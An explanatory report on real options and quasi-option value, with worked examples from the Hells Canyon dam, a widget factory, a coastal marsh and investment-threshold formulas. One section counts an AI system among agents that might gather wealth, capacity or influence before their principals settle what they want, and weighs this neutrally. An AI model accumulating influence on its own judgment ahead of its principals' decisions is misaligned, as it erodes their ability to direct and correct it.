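# Real options and quasi-option value: irreversible choices under uncertainty, and whether to accumulate first and decide later

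## What makes a choice irreversible, and why does that matter under uncertainty?

Real options theory and the theory of quasi-option value are branches of economics that deal with choices people cannot undo but will understand better later. When someone can postpone such a choice and expects to learn something useful in the meantime, keeping it open has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Environmental economists developed this idea for forests and rivers and called the value quasi-option value, while financial economists developed it for factories and other business investments under the name real options. The two measures are closely related but do not always give the same number.

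In the 1960s a group of private power companies wanted to build a hydroelectric dam at High Mountain Sheep, a site on the Snake River in Hells Canyon, in the northwestern United States. They could build it at once or ten years later, but nobody could restore the canyon once the dam was built. The economists Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) used this dispute as their test case in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*. They remarked that much of the conflict between preserving land and developing it would vanish if such a transformation were reversible.

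### How the ordinary rule values a project

Comparing a dam with a wild river requires a way to value outcomes that are uncertain and arrive at different dates. The expected value of an uncertain outcome is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. A salmon run with a 40% chance of being worth $300 million and a 60% chance of being worth $50 million has an expected value of $150 million. Discounting converts future money into today's money. At a rate of 10% a year, $110 next year is worth $100 now. Net present value (NPV) is the sum of expected benefits minus costs, all discounted to today. A project that costs $800 now and brings benefits worth $1,100 in today's money has an NPV of $300, and the ordinary rule is to accept any project whose NPV is positive. A sunk cost is spending that no later decision can recover. If a firm pays $800 for a machine that it could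 resell for only $500, then $300 is sunk from the moment of purchase.

The discount rate matters a good deal. Fisher and colleagues calculated that developing the canyon had a present value of about $18.5 million at 8% and about $9.9 million at 10%.

Fisher and colleagues estimated the first year's benefits from leaving the canyon alone at $895,000, almost half of it from fishing. A conventional analysis credited the dam with about $2.9 million a year, roughly three times as much. Fisher and colleagues objected that this comparison held both figures at their starting levels. Newer power plants would make electricity from other sources cheaper, reducing the dam's advantage, while a growing and richer population would place a rising value on wilderness, which nobody can manufacture. Once they allowed for these trends, at a 9% discount rate and with mid-range assumptions about growth, preservation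 needed only about $80,000 of benefits in its first year to match the dam, about one-eleventh of their estimate.

This argument relies on irreversibility but not on learning, because the planner in their model already knows the trends. Irreversibility still matters to this planner, who should develop less now if they foresee wanting less development later and cannot "undevelop" the land. But a planner who knows the trends has no reason to wait and see, and Fisher and colleagues concluded that the companies should build the dam immediately, if at all. A planner has reason to wait only if they might be wrong about the trends, a possibility Fisher and colleagues touched on. If energy costs stopped falling, planners could still revise a decision not to build, but they could not undo flooding the canyon.

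The U.S. Supreme Court had considered the same point a few years earlier, in *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967). The Commission, which licensed dams, had given the companies their license. The Secretary of the Interior had asked it to postpone the decision, arguing that the region would have enough power for years and that researchers needed time to find out whether salmon could get past such high dams. The majority sent the case back. It held that the Commission had assumed that someone must build the dam, and must build it now, without finding out whether building later or not at all would serve the public better. Justice Harlan dissented, pointing to 14,327 pages of testimony and exhibits and arguing that Congress had left this judgment to the Commission. The Secretary had since changed his mind and wanted a dam without delay, as Harlan noted, but nobody ever built it.

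### What the value of waiting depends on

The Secretary's original request described a case that met all the theory's conditions. Flooding the canyon would be permanent, the resulting loss of fish was unknown, and research under way might reveal it before the next chance to decide. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's cost-benefit handbook, gives the general conditions as uncertainty, irreversibility, and the chance to wait and learn.

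In this report, an irreversible action is one that people cannot undo later, or can undo only at a significant cost. Irreversibility therefore comes in degrees. A farmer who clears an old forest can let trees grow back, and the new forest may look much the same, but the OECD chapter notes that its ecology will differ. Business investments can also be partly irreversible. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a steel plant, which can make only steel. Its owner could sell it to another steel company, but if demand for steel has collapsed, the buyer will pay little. Office equipment and cars suit almost any business, yet even new ones resell far below their purchase price because buyers suspect that the seller is getting rid of a bad one. Hiring is partly irreversible too, because recruiting, training and firing are costly.

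Pindyck's own example shows how the conditions work together. A firm can build a widget factory for $800. The factory makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The discount rate is 10%, and nobody will buy the factory once the firm has built it. If the firm builds now, the NPV is

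−800 + 100 × (1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + …) = −800 + 1,100 = $300.

The firm does better to wait a year and build only if the price rises, although under the ordinary rule it would build now. If it waits, half the time it will spend $800 on a factory worth $1,650, and half the time it will do nothing. Discounted to today, that plan is worth 0.5 × 850/1.1, or about $386, which is $86 more than building now.

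That $86 is the value of avoiding the bad outcome minus the cost of delay. In the bad outcome, the firm would own a factory worth $550 that cost $800. A 50% chance of avoiding that $250 loss a year from now is worth about $114 today. By waiting, the firm gives up its first $100 of sales but keeps its $800 for another year, which is worth about $73, so the net cost of delay is about $27.

Changing one feature of the example at a time shows what each condition contributes.

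| Version of the example | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| As Pindyck sets it up | $300 | $386 |
| The price is certain to stay at $100 | $300 | $273 |
| The price will change, but the firm must order the factory before seeing it | $300 | $273 |
| The firm can resell the factory next year for the full $800 | $414 | $386 |

Without uncertainty, waiting a year only postpones a gain of $300, and $300 next year is worth $273 today. Waiting can also lose money when the price is uncertain, because information has value to the firm only if it might change the firm's decision. If the price can move only to $120 or $80, the factory is worth building either way, so the firm loses by waiting to find out. With these figures, the price has to swing by about $33 in each direction before waiting pays.

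Without learning, the result is the same $273. The firm knows no more when it finally decides, and it has lost a year. The OECD chapter states explicitly that delay gains nothing where it cannot resolve the ignorance, which limits when advice to be patient applies.

If the firm can get its money back, it should build at once, collect the first year's $100, and sell if the price falls. Even a partial refund is enough to make building now the better plan in this example, as long as the resale price is above $740. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, states the general principle that if people can reverse a decision later at no cost, they can leave the prospect of better information out of today's analysis. Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, explains why, using a piece of forest that a planner can develop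 at either of two dates. When development is reversible, the problem splits into two separate ones, and the planner does what is best at each date. The later information is still useful when it comes, but it gives the planner no reason to wait.

Irreversibility affects the decision only if the firm also has a later chance to act. If the firm had to build today or never, it would build, and the ordinary rule would be correct. Pindyck gives the examples of a patent about to expire and a competitor about to enter a market with room for only one firm. In many other cases the firm can wait at a cost, and the larger that cost, the less irreversibility should affect the decision.

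None of this depends on a dislike of risk, because the firm in the example judges its options by their average outcomes. It could remove the risk by selling widgets in advance at a fixed price, but Pindyck shows that this would only guarantee the $300 from building now, which is less than the $386 from waiting.

The example favors waiting partly because the firm does no damage by waiting. In climate policy, a government that postpones emissions controls avoids spending it could never recover, but warming continues in the meantime, and that may also be irreversible. The OECD chapter considers both irreversibilities, and when both are present, uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether the government should favor acting now or waiting.

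### Two literatures

The environmental work began with Weisbrod (1964), *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*, which argued that people may value being able to use a service such as a park or hospital even if they seldom or never do, so fees from actual users understate its worth. Later economists treated this "option value" as a matter of attitudes to risk, and Mäler shows that it can be positive or negative. Quasi-option value came a decade later, when Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower the net benefit of an activity and justify restricting it. Claude Henry published a parallel argument the same year. As Dasgupta points out, their decision maker need not be averse to risk.

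The financial line of work began when Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, asked why companies do not borrow as much as they can. He observed that part of a company's market value consists of opportunities for future investment. Such an opportunity resembles a call option, which is the right, without the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. The cost of the future investment corresponds to the set price. In the published version (1977), he called these opportunities "real options". Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out in 1986 when a firm should invest in a project whose value changes randomly, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck published a book on the subject in 1994. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the book's option value relates to the one in environmental economics.

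### Gathering, spending or leaving alone

The widget firm knows that it wants profit, even though it does not know next year's price, and the forest planner knows to choose the larger benefit without knowing what the forest is worth. But an agent may hold resources for other people, its principals, who have not yet worked out what they want for its own sake (their final values). The agent might be a trustee, a foundation, a government acting for future citizens, or an AI system. It can spend the resources on its best present guess about those values, leave things as they are, or accumulate first and decide later. The last policy means gathering more flexible resources, such as wealth, capacity or influence, that could later be put to many different ends, and leaving the choice of ends until more is known.

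In the terms of the factory example, spending looks like building and leaving things alone looks like waiting. Gathering more is harder to place.

Accumulating resources resembles waiting, because it commits the agent to no particular end. Money in the bank can pay for a hospital or a nature reserve. Accumulating can even create new options. Pindyck observes that a firm's opportunities to invest often come from technological knowledge, reputation and market position built up over years. But building these up is itself an investment, and much of the spending is sunk. A steel company, for example, cannot resell its past advertising. Accumulating resources may also use up the very thing the agent's principals turn out to want.

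Suppose a trustee had held Hells Canyon for people who were unsure whether they cared more about wild rivers or hospitals. The trustee could have built the dam, sold the power and saved the proceeds. If the people had later settled on hospitals, building the dam would have been a sensible way to wait, since it left them richer and still able to choose which hospitals to fund. If they had settled on the river, building the dam would have been an irreversible step that the savings could not undo. The two cases differ in convertibility, which is how much of a wanted thing a unit of accumulated resources can later produce or restore. Convertibility is high for hospitals and close to zero for a drowned canyon.

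Leaving the canyon alone would have kept both possibilities open, but the trustee would have earned nothing from the power in the meantime, and someone else might have taken the site. At High Mountain Sheep, a second applicant, the Washington Public Power Supply System, was competing for a license that would have excluded the first. So whether building the dam counts as waiting or investing depends on what the trustee's principals want, and the trustee has to act before they have worked that out.

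## What is quasi-option value?

The widget firm gained $86 by waiting a year, which was the value of learning the price minus the cost of delay. Quasi-option value is the gain from expecting to learn before a later decision, given that the decision maker does not take the irreversible step now. It does not subtract the cost of delay.

### A model with two decisions

Arrow and Fisher built a model of this situation in 1974, and so did Claude Henry. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restated both in a simpler form. In their version, a planner can develop a tract of wild land now, later, or never, and development cannot be undone. The planner knows what the land would yield in the first period, whether developed or left wild, but not what it would yield in the second.

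The planner may find out before the second period begins. Fisher and Hanemann have in mind research such as studies of a plant's medicinal properties, which scientists can do whether or not anyone develops the land. The case for some development is stronger if only drilling can reveal whether a site holds oil. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that benefits change linearly with the area developed, so the planner does best by developing either the whole tract or none of it.

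Let B₁(1) be the first-period benefit of developing now, and B₁(0) the first-period benefit of preserving. Let B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ) be the second-period benefits of developed and wild land, in today's money, where θ is what the planner does not yet know. E means expected value.

If the planner develops now, nothing remains to decide, and the two periods together are worth

B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

Learning θ later doesn't change this amount.

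If the planner preserves now and expects to learn θ, they can pick the better use once they know it. From today's point of view, preserving is then worth

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

If the planner preserves now but expects to learn nothing, they can only pick the use with the better average, and preserving is worth

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

Quasi-option value is the difference between these two values of preserving:

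E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

This difference is never negative. A planner who learns θ could ignore it, choose whatever looked best on average, and do as well as a planner who learns nothing. When the other use turns out to be better, the informed planner can switch and gain. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that for a convex function, one whose graph never bends downward, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Taking the larger of two numbers is a convex function.

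### An example

Suppose a regional government owns a coastal marsh that it could drain for farmland, either now or in ten years. In the meantime, hydrologists will find out whether the marsh protects a nearby town from floods. The table gives made-up benefits in millions of today's dollars.

| | Next ten years | After that |
|---|---|---|
| Drained | 11 | 50 |
| Left as marsh | 4 | 80 if it protects the town (40% chance), 20 if it does not (60% chance) |

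Draining now is worth 11 + 50 = 61. Leaving the marsh alone forever is worth 4 + (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20) = 48. The NPV of draining is 61 − 48 = 13, so the ordinary rule favors draining.

Draining now still looks better if the government considers that it could drain later but ignores what it could learn from the hydrologists. After the first ten years, farmland is worth 50 and the marsh is worth 44 on average, so the government would plan to drain then. Preserving for now is therefore worth 4 + 50 = 54, which is less than the 61 from draining now.

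Once the government takes the hydrologists into account, it should preserve the marsh for now. It can then keep the marsh if the marsh protects the town and drain it otherwise, so preserving is worth 4 + (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50) = 66, which is 5 more than draining now. Without the hydrologists, preserving is worth 54, so the quasi-option value is 66 − 54 = 12.

The 12 comes entirely from the 40% chance that the marsh protects the town, in which case it is worth 30 more than farmland (40% of 30 is 12). *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) describes this quantity as the expected loss in the cases where the decision maker would undo the development if they could. As with the widget factory, findings that could not change the decision would be worth nothing. The government would also have no reason to wait if it could restore a drained marsh at no cost.

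### The 1974 claims

Arrow and Fisher started from a complaint by the economist Allen Kneese that studies of pollution damage treated a matter of probability as certain. Analysts often did this by replacing an uncertain benefit with its average, as the government did when it compared 54 with 61. In 1997, Fisher included himself among the generations of analysts who had done so.

When development is irreversible and information will arrive in the meantime, this shortcut makes immediate development look better than it is. According to Graham-Tomasi, Henry used the term "irreversibility effect" much as Arrow and Fisher used "quasi-option value", to mean the fall in the expected net benefits of development once the planner takes uncertainty and learning into account. Some later economists instead use Henry's phrase for the claim that a decision maker who expects better information will choose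 a more flexible position today.

In the all-or-nothing model, the error from ignoring learning equals the quasi-option value. Draining the marsh now is worth 61 whether or not the government expects to learn anything, so the only error is to undervalue preserving by 12. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, therefore treat quasi-option value as a "shadow tax" on development, which the planner counts although nobody collects it. Subtracting 12 from 61 leaves 49, which is 5 less than the 54 that preserving is worth when learning is ignored. That difference of 5 is the true advantage of preserving. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, reach the same result with a subsidy to preservation.

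### Quasi-option value as a value of information

Decision theorists already had a related measure, the value of information, which is the most that a decision maker should pay to learn something before deciding. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value is distinct from this measure. Quasi-option value is the value of information to someone who has already ruled out developing now.

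In the marsh example, the government would drain now and get 61 if it expected no findings from the hydrologists, but it will preserve the marsh and get 66 if it expects them. The hydrologists' work is therefore worth 5 to a government that has not yet decided. It is worth 12 to a government already committed to preserving the marsh for ten years, which would get only 54 without it. Both values depend on the chance that the marsh protects the town.

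| Chance that the marsh protects the town | Drain now | Preserve, no learning | Preserve, with learning | Quasi-option value | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 54 | 57 | 3 | 0 |
| 40% | 61 | 54 | 66 | 12 | 5 |
| 70% | 61 | 66 | 75 | 9 | 9 |

At 10%, the government should drain now even if it expects to learn, so it should pay nothing for the findings. At 70%, it should preserve even if it expects to learn nothing, so the two measures are equal. Fisher and Hanemann prove that in the all-or-nothing model, quasi-option value is never smaller than the value of information.

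Quasi-option value can also come from the prospect of learning that nature is less valuable than expected. In the 70% row, preserving is already the better bet, and the 9 comes from a 30% chance of learning that the marsh protects nobody and that farmland would be worth 30 more. By waiting, the government keeps the ability to either preserve the marsh or farm it.

Hanemann's interpretation suggests a way to measure quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann propose asking a planner how much they would pay for information about future benefits, assuming that they do not develop the site in the meantime. They admit that the question would be complex for anybody, though the respondent would be a professional decision maker rather than a member of the public.

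Fisher and Hanemann also tried a calculation, using a wild relative of corn that botanists found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, in the 1970s. The plant grows back every year without replanting. If breeders could cross it with ordinary corn, farmers might avoid much of the cost of preparing the ground and reseeding. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance that developing it would bring some benefit, up to $7 billion.

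On these assumptions, the expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. The quasi-option value was $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore preserve the land for now unless developing it would bring at least $0.328 billion more than preserving it in the first period alone. A planner who preserves now can still develop later and collect the larger benefits, so the gap in future benefits is not a reason to develop immediately. Fisher and Hanemann chose the probabilities for illustration and call the example partly hypothetical, so the $0.328 billion shows how the method works and is not an estimate of what the habitat was worth.

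### The older option value

Arrow and Fisher put "quasi" in the name because economists were already using "option value" for Weisbrod's idea about parks and hospitals that people seldom use. In 1971, Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman turned this idea into a measure based on risk aversion. They compared the most a person would pay now for the right to visit later at a set price with the person's expected surplus, the average amount by which a visit would be worth more than its price.

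Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of wanting to visit a park next year, and a visit would then be worth $100 more to her than the entry fee. Her expected surplus is $50. If she dislikes the risk of finding the park closed, she might pay $55 today to guarantee that it stays open. The extra $5 is her option value, which works like an insurance premium.

Option value can also be negative. Suppose she will want to visit only if she keeps her job. If she buys the guarantee now and then loses her job, she will have paid for something she doesn't use when she needs the money most, so she may offer less than $50. Preservation can also bring risks, and Fisher and Krutilla mention floods and power failures. Cicchetti and Freeman had concluded that option value is never negative, while Richard Schmalensee argued in 1972 that it could take either sign. Anderson (1980) tried to reconcile the two views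 in *A note on option value and the expected value of consumer's surplus*. By 1997, Fisher reported general agreement that either sign is possible.

Quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion, but a risk-averse planner can use the same formulas by measuring benefits in utility, where an extra dollar adds less the richer a person is. The older concept, option value, concerns how people feel about bearing a risk, so it can exist even when nobody expects to learn anything that would change a decision. Many economists later dropped the "quasi", so "option value" in an environmental study can mean either concept.

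### When development can be partial

Hanemann warned that some of these conclusions must be modified when the planner can develop any fraction of the tract. Learning still cannot lower the value of preserving all of it. But Fisher and Krutilla report that a planner who expects to learn will not necessarily develop less land now than one who does not. In the all-or-nothing model, expecting to learn raises the value of preserving and leaves the value of developing unchanged, so it can only push the planner toward preserving. If the planner can develop half the tract, expecting to learn also raises the value of that choice, because the other half is still undecided, and the increase may be larger than for preserving the whole tract.

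Extra assumptions can restore the original result. Fisher and Krutilla divide the tract into plots and show that, if the benefits of one plot do not depend on what happens to the others, a planner who expects to learn will develop no more plots than one who does not. They concede that this independence is the less plausible part. A forest's wildlife, for example, may need the whole forest. Graham-Tomasi gets the same result for a planner whose benefits depend only on how much land is developed and how much is wild, with each further hectare of either adding less than the last.

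When partial development is possible, two quantities that are equal in the all-or-nothing model also differ: the total gain from learning, and the tax per hectare that would lead a planner who ignores learning to develop the right amount. Graham-Tomasi suggested calling this tax the "quasi-option tax". The total gain can't be negative, but Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, finds that the tax can take either sign without further restrictions on the model.

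### A positive value is not a reason to wait

Even in the simple model, a positive quasi-option value does not mean that the planner should wait. It is positive whenever the news might change the later decision, which is true of many projects. In the 10% row of the table, the quasi-option value is 3, but draining now is worth 61 and waiting for the findings is worth 57, because the first ten years of farming bring 7 more than the marsh would.

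Fisher and Hanemann wrote their 1985 note because they thought Freeman, in a 1984 article, had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preserving land. Freeman had observed, correctly, that preserving the land can be worse than developing it, and had concluded that quasi-option value can be negative. Arrow and Fisher had written in 1974 that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a project, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way."

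Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit. The value of 66 for preserving the marsh already allows for learning, so adding the quasi-option value of 12 would count the value of learning twice.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the planner should act now only if the NPV exceeds the quasi-option value plus the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. With a 40% chance that the marsh protects the town, the NPV of draining now is 13, which is more than the quasi-option value of 12. But the NPV compares draining now with never draining, and the government could also drain in ten years. That possibility is worth 54 − 48 = 6 even without the findings. The two option values add up to 18, which is more than the NPV, so the government should wait.

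In Traeger's example, the decision to wait depends on how much the planner discounts the future. A project costs 1 and will pay either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so its NPV is 1. By waiting one period, the planner can learn the payoff and invest only if the project will succeed. If 1 next period is worth 0.9 today, waiting is worth 1.35 and the planner should wait. If it is worth 0.6, waiting is worth 0.9 and the planner should invest immediately, although the quasi-option value is still 0.3.

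## How far above its cost must an irreversible investment be worth before one should make it?

A firm that can wait should delay some investments even when their NPV is positive. The NPV needed to justify investing immediately depends on the project's cost, how far its value might fall, and what the firm loses by waiting. Pindyck's widget factory example illustrates this with simple arithmetic, and a formula from financial economics extends the result to projects whose value changes continuously.

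### The break-even cost of the widget factory

When the factory costs $800, waiting a year to see whether the widget price rises from $100 to $150 or falls to $50 is worth $386, $86 more than building now.

The $86 difference is also what the firm saves by waiting minus what it gives up. It gives up the first year's $100 and, because it won't build if the price falls, the sales it would have made at the low price. Those sales, $50 a year forever from next year, would be worth $500 today, so a half chance of them is worth $250. The firm therefore gives up $350. It also replaces a payment of $800 now with a half chance of paying $800 next year, which costs $364 in today's money. That saves $436, which is $86 more than it gives up.

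If the factory were cheaper, waiting would save less, but the firm would still give up $350 by waiting. The saving is about 54.5% of the cost, so it falls to $350 when the factory costs about $642. Pindyck therefore concludes that the firm should build at once if the cost is below $642 and wait if it is above. At $642, the factory's expected sales are worth $1,100, or 1.7 times its cost. If the cost is between $642 and $1,100, the firm would build now under the ordinary rule, but it would do better to wait.

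Pindyck also keeps the cost at $800 and varies the chance that the price will rise. The firm should build now only if that chance is above 88%. At 88%, the factory is worth $1,480, or 1.85 times its cost.

### Why only bad news matters

The $150 price does not affect the $86 gap between $436 and $350, because if the price rises, the firm will sell widgets at $150 from next year onward whether it builds this year or next. If the high price were $1,000 instead, building now would be worth $4,550 and waiting would be worth $4,636, so the firm would still gain $86 by waiting. But a change in the low price can change the decision. If the low price were above about $67, the firm should build now.

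Bernanke proved a general version of this result in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980). An investor should commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay exceeds the expected mistake, which is the probability that new information will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the mistake's expected size. The size of the mistake is what the investor would then pay to undo the commitment and have the choice back. For the widget firm, the expected mistake is the $114 worked out earlier and the net cost of delay is $27, so the firm should wait.

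The version published in 1983 contains what economists now call the bad news principle. Given what a project earns today, whether to invest now depends on the possible bad news, not the possible good news. Bernanke points out that an investor may therefore be right to accept a project with a small NPV and postpone one with an enormous NPV. For example, if next year's widget price will be either $95 or $70, building now is worth $125 and waiting is worth $111, so the firm should build. It should postpone the factory worth $4,550, because the widget price in that case might fall to $50.

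Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, uses the principle to predict that a price ceiling or a tax that affects only very high profits makes a project less valuable but does not change the point at which a firm should invest. For example, a law that capped the widget price at $120 would halve the NPV of building now, from $300 to $150, but the firm would gain the same $86 by waiting.

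To explain why investment sometimes collapses across a whole economy, Bernanke imagined a country that imports its energy and faces a new exporters' cartel, which may or may not last. Firms can buy equipment that uses a lot of energy or equipment that saves it, and either purchase could prove a mistake. Investment can then collapse even though equipment looks like a better asset than uncommitted funds. Bernanke notes that uncertainty does not have this effect if nobody expects it to shrink soon.

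Bernanke also modeled how firmly an investor believes an estimate. The investor's estimated chance of success is the share of white marbles in an urn, and each new observation adds one white or one black marble. One more marble can change the estimate a lot if the urn holds a few, but hardly at all if it holds thousands. He shows that an investor with few marbles should commit less than an investor with many, even when their estimates are the same.

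Both results apply to a trustee deciding whether to spend money on a best guess about what the principals want. The trustee needs to know how bad a wrong guess would be and how much evidence supports the guess. Discovering a much better use for the money would count as bad news in Bernanke's sense, because the trustee would regret having already spent it.

### The right to invest as a call option

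The widget firm's right to build works like a call option, with the factory in place of the share. The firm can pay $800 for a factory worth $1,650 if the price rises, and can choose not to build if it falls.

Building uses up the firm's option, which is worth $386, so Pindyck counts that value as part of the cost of building now. The full cost is $800 + $386 = $1,186, more than the $1,100 the factory is worth.

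He also shows that the option should sell for $386 in a market. Suppose an investor buys the right to build the factory and sells 8.5 widgets short, which means borrowing them, selling them today for $850, and promising to return 8.5 widgets next year. If the price rises to $150, the right is worth $850 and replacing the widgets costs $1,275, a net loss of $425. If the price falls to $50, the right is worthless and replacing the widgets costs $425, so the net loss is again $425.

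The investor also has to pay the lender $10 per widget for the year, $85 in total. Without this payment, nobody would hold widgets, because on average their price stays the same while safe investments earn 10%. The investor will therefore lose $510 next year whatever happens to the price. At 10% interest, this is equivalent to losing $464 today, so a fair price for the right to build is $850 − $464 = $386.

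Economists value financial options in the same way, and the method does not require knowing how much investors dislike risk. It works only if some traded asset moves in step with the uncertain value. Pindyck notes that there may be no such asset for a new product unlike anything on sale. The firm can still compare the average outcomes of building and waiting, but it has to choose a discount rate without a theory for determining the correct one. A trustee who is uncertain about what people will turn out to value is in the same position, because that is not traded on any market.

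Someone who holds a call option on a share that pays no dividends should never use it early, because the option already captures any rise in the share's price. If the share pays dividends, the holder misses them by waiting, which can make early use worthwhile. For the widget firm, the missed dividend is the first year's $100 of sales.

### A project whose value keeps changing

In the widget example, the uncertainty ends after a year, but most firms go on learning for as long as they wait. McDonald and Siegel worked out when to invest in that situation in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982, published in a journal in 1986). They begin with a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. Building it would damage the park's ecology irreparably, but the government could reverse a decision to wait at any time. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs,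 including the lost value of the park, by a certain positive amount.

In the basic model, an investor can pay a fixed cost I at any time and receive a project worth V. The investor knows V today but not what it will be later. V follows geometric Brownian motion, which means that it changes by a random percentage in each short period, and the distribution of these percentages does not depend on V's current level or its past. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the percentage change over a year. If σ is 20%, the change in V will be within roughly 20 percentage points of its expected change in about two years out of three.

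The best plan is to pick a trigger value and invest when V first reaches it. A higher trigger brings a larger profit, but V will take longer to reach it and may never do so. To compare triggers, the investor needs to know how much a dollar paid on the day V reaches the trigger is worth today.

Because the percentage changes do not depend on the level of V, V is as likely to go from $200 to $400 within any given time as from $100 to $200. If a dollar paid when V first doubles is worth 25 cents today, a dollar paid when V first quadruples is worth a quarter of that, or about 6 cents. In general, a dollar paid when V first reaches a trigger C is worth (V/C)^β today, where β depends on the interest rate, the volatility and the cost of delay. In this example β is 2.

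The table shows what this means for a project that costs $100 and is worth exactly $100 today.

| Trigger | Profit when V reaches it | Value today of a dollar paid then | Value of the plan today |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | $1.00 | $0 |
| $150 | $50 | $0.44 | $22 |
| $200 | $100 | $0.25 | $25 |
| $300 | $200 | $0.11 | $22 |
| $400 | $300 | $0.06 | $19 |

The best trigger is $200, twice the cost. Raising it by 1% from there would add $2 to a profit of $100, an increase of 2%. It would also reduce the value of each dollar by about 2%, so there is nothing more to gain. For other values of β, the two percentages are equal when C/(C − I) = β, which gives the general rule:

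invest when V reaches β/(β − 1) × I.

Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1999), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Investment Rules*, observe that an investor choosing how valuable a project must become before investing faces the same problem as a shop owner setting a price. A higher price earns more on each sale but reduces the number of sales. If a 1% price increase reduces sales by β%, the most profitable price is β/(β − 1) times the cost of supplying one more unit. Similarly, waiting for a higher project value increases the investor's profit but makes each dollar of it worth less today.

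Maoz objects that this trade-off, in which waiting makes the net benefit larger but delays it, describes only projects that pay a single reward. If a project earns profits year after year, the high profits arrive whether or not the firm waits. In his account, the firm gives up the profits it could have earned in the meantime to pay the cost later. This is the same comparison as the one between $350 and $436 in the widget example.

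### Where β comes from

The cost of delay, δ, is the return investors would require for owning the project minus the rate at which they expect its value to grow. Pindyck's example is an apartment building. Suppose investors require 10% a year from such buildings and expect the building's value to grow by 6% a year. The remaining 4% has to come from rent, and someone with only the right to buy the building misses that rent, so δ is 4%. Pindyck notes that δ can also reflect rivals entering the market.

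The investor also needs r, the interest rate on safe assets. As in the example with 8.5 widgets, the investor can calculate as if nobody minded risk and V grew by r − δ a year on average. The right to invest pays no income while the investor waits, so its value must grow by r a year on average. That value is proportional to V^β, so β is the power for which V^β grows at the rate r on average.

This is easy to check when r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%. V does not grow on average, so suppose that it either rises by 20% or falls by 20%. V² is then multiplied by 1.44 or 0.64, which averages 1.04, so V² grows by 4%, and β is 2. The exact formula, which Pindyck gives, is

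β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

Three cases show how the rule works.

- If r = δ = 4% and σ = 20%, then β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2, and the investor should wait until the project is worth 2 times its cost.
- If σ is 40% instead, then β = ½ + √(¼ + ½) ≈ 1.37, and the threshold is about 3.7 times the cost.
- If σ is 20% and δ is 8%, then β = 1½ + √(2¼ + 2) ≈ 3.56, and the threshold is about 1.4 times the cost.

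These are not extreme assumptions. Pindyck considers a volatility of 20% or 30% conservative for many projects, and McDonald and Siegel put the volatility of the whole stock market at 20%. Pindyck (1986), in *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, reports that in many of the cases economists had calculated, a project should be undertaken only if it was worth at least twice its direct cost.

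An investor who follows the rule may never invest, as McDonald and Siegel note. In the first case, a project worth exactly its cost today will either double in value at some point or fall toward zero without doubling. Since its value does not grow on average, the chance that it doubles is one half, so under the best plan half of such projects are never built.

### What raises and lowers the threshold

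The table uses the formula with an interest rate of 4%. Each entry is the minimum ratio of a project's value to its cost that justifies investing.

| Volatility (σ) | δ = 2% | δ = 4% | δ = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 6.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Greater volatility raises the threshold because it makes bad news potentially worse. It also makes the right to invest more valuable, so a firm can become more valuable while investing less. Pindyck suggests this happened to oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them.

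This result assumes that δ stays the same when volatility rises. McDonald and Siegel point out that investors may demand a higher return from a more volatile project if its value moves with the stock market. That makes waiting more costly, so the right to invest may lose value.

The threshold is at least as sensitive to δ. If δ were zero, the firm would lose nothing by waiting, and Pindyck notes that it would never invest, however high the NPV. As δ becomes very large, the threshold falls toward the cost and the ordinary rule becomes correct again. McDonald and Siegel calculate thresholds for a project with a volatility of about 14%, at an interest rate of 2%. The project must be worth 2 times its cost if investors expect no growth in its value, 1.2 times if they expect its value to fall by 5% a year, and 1.04 times if they expect it to fall by 25% a year.

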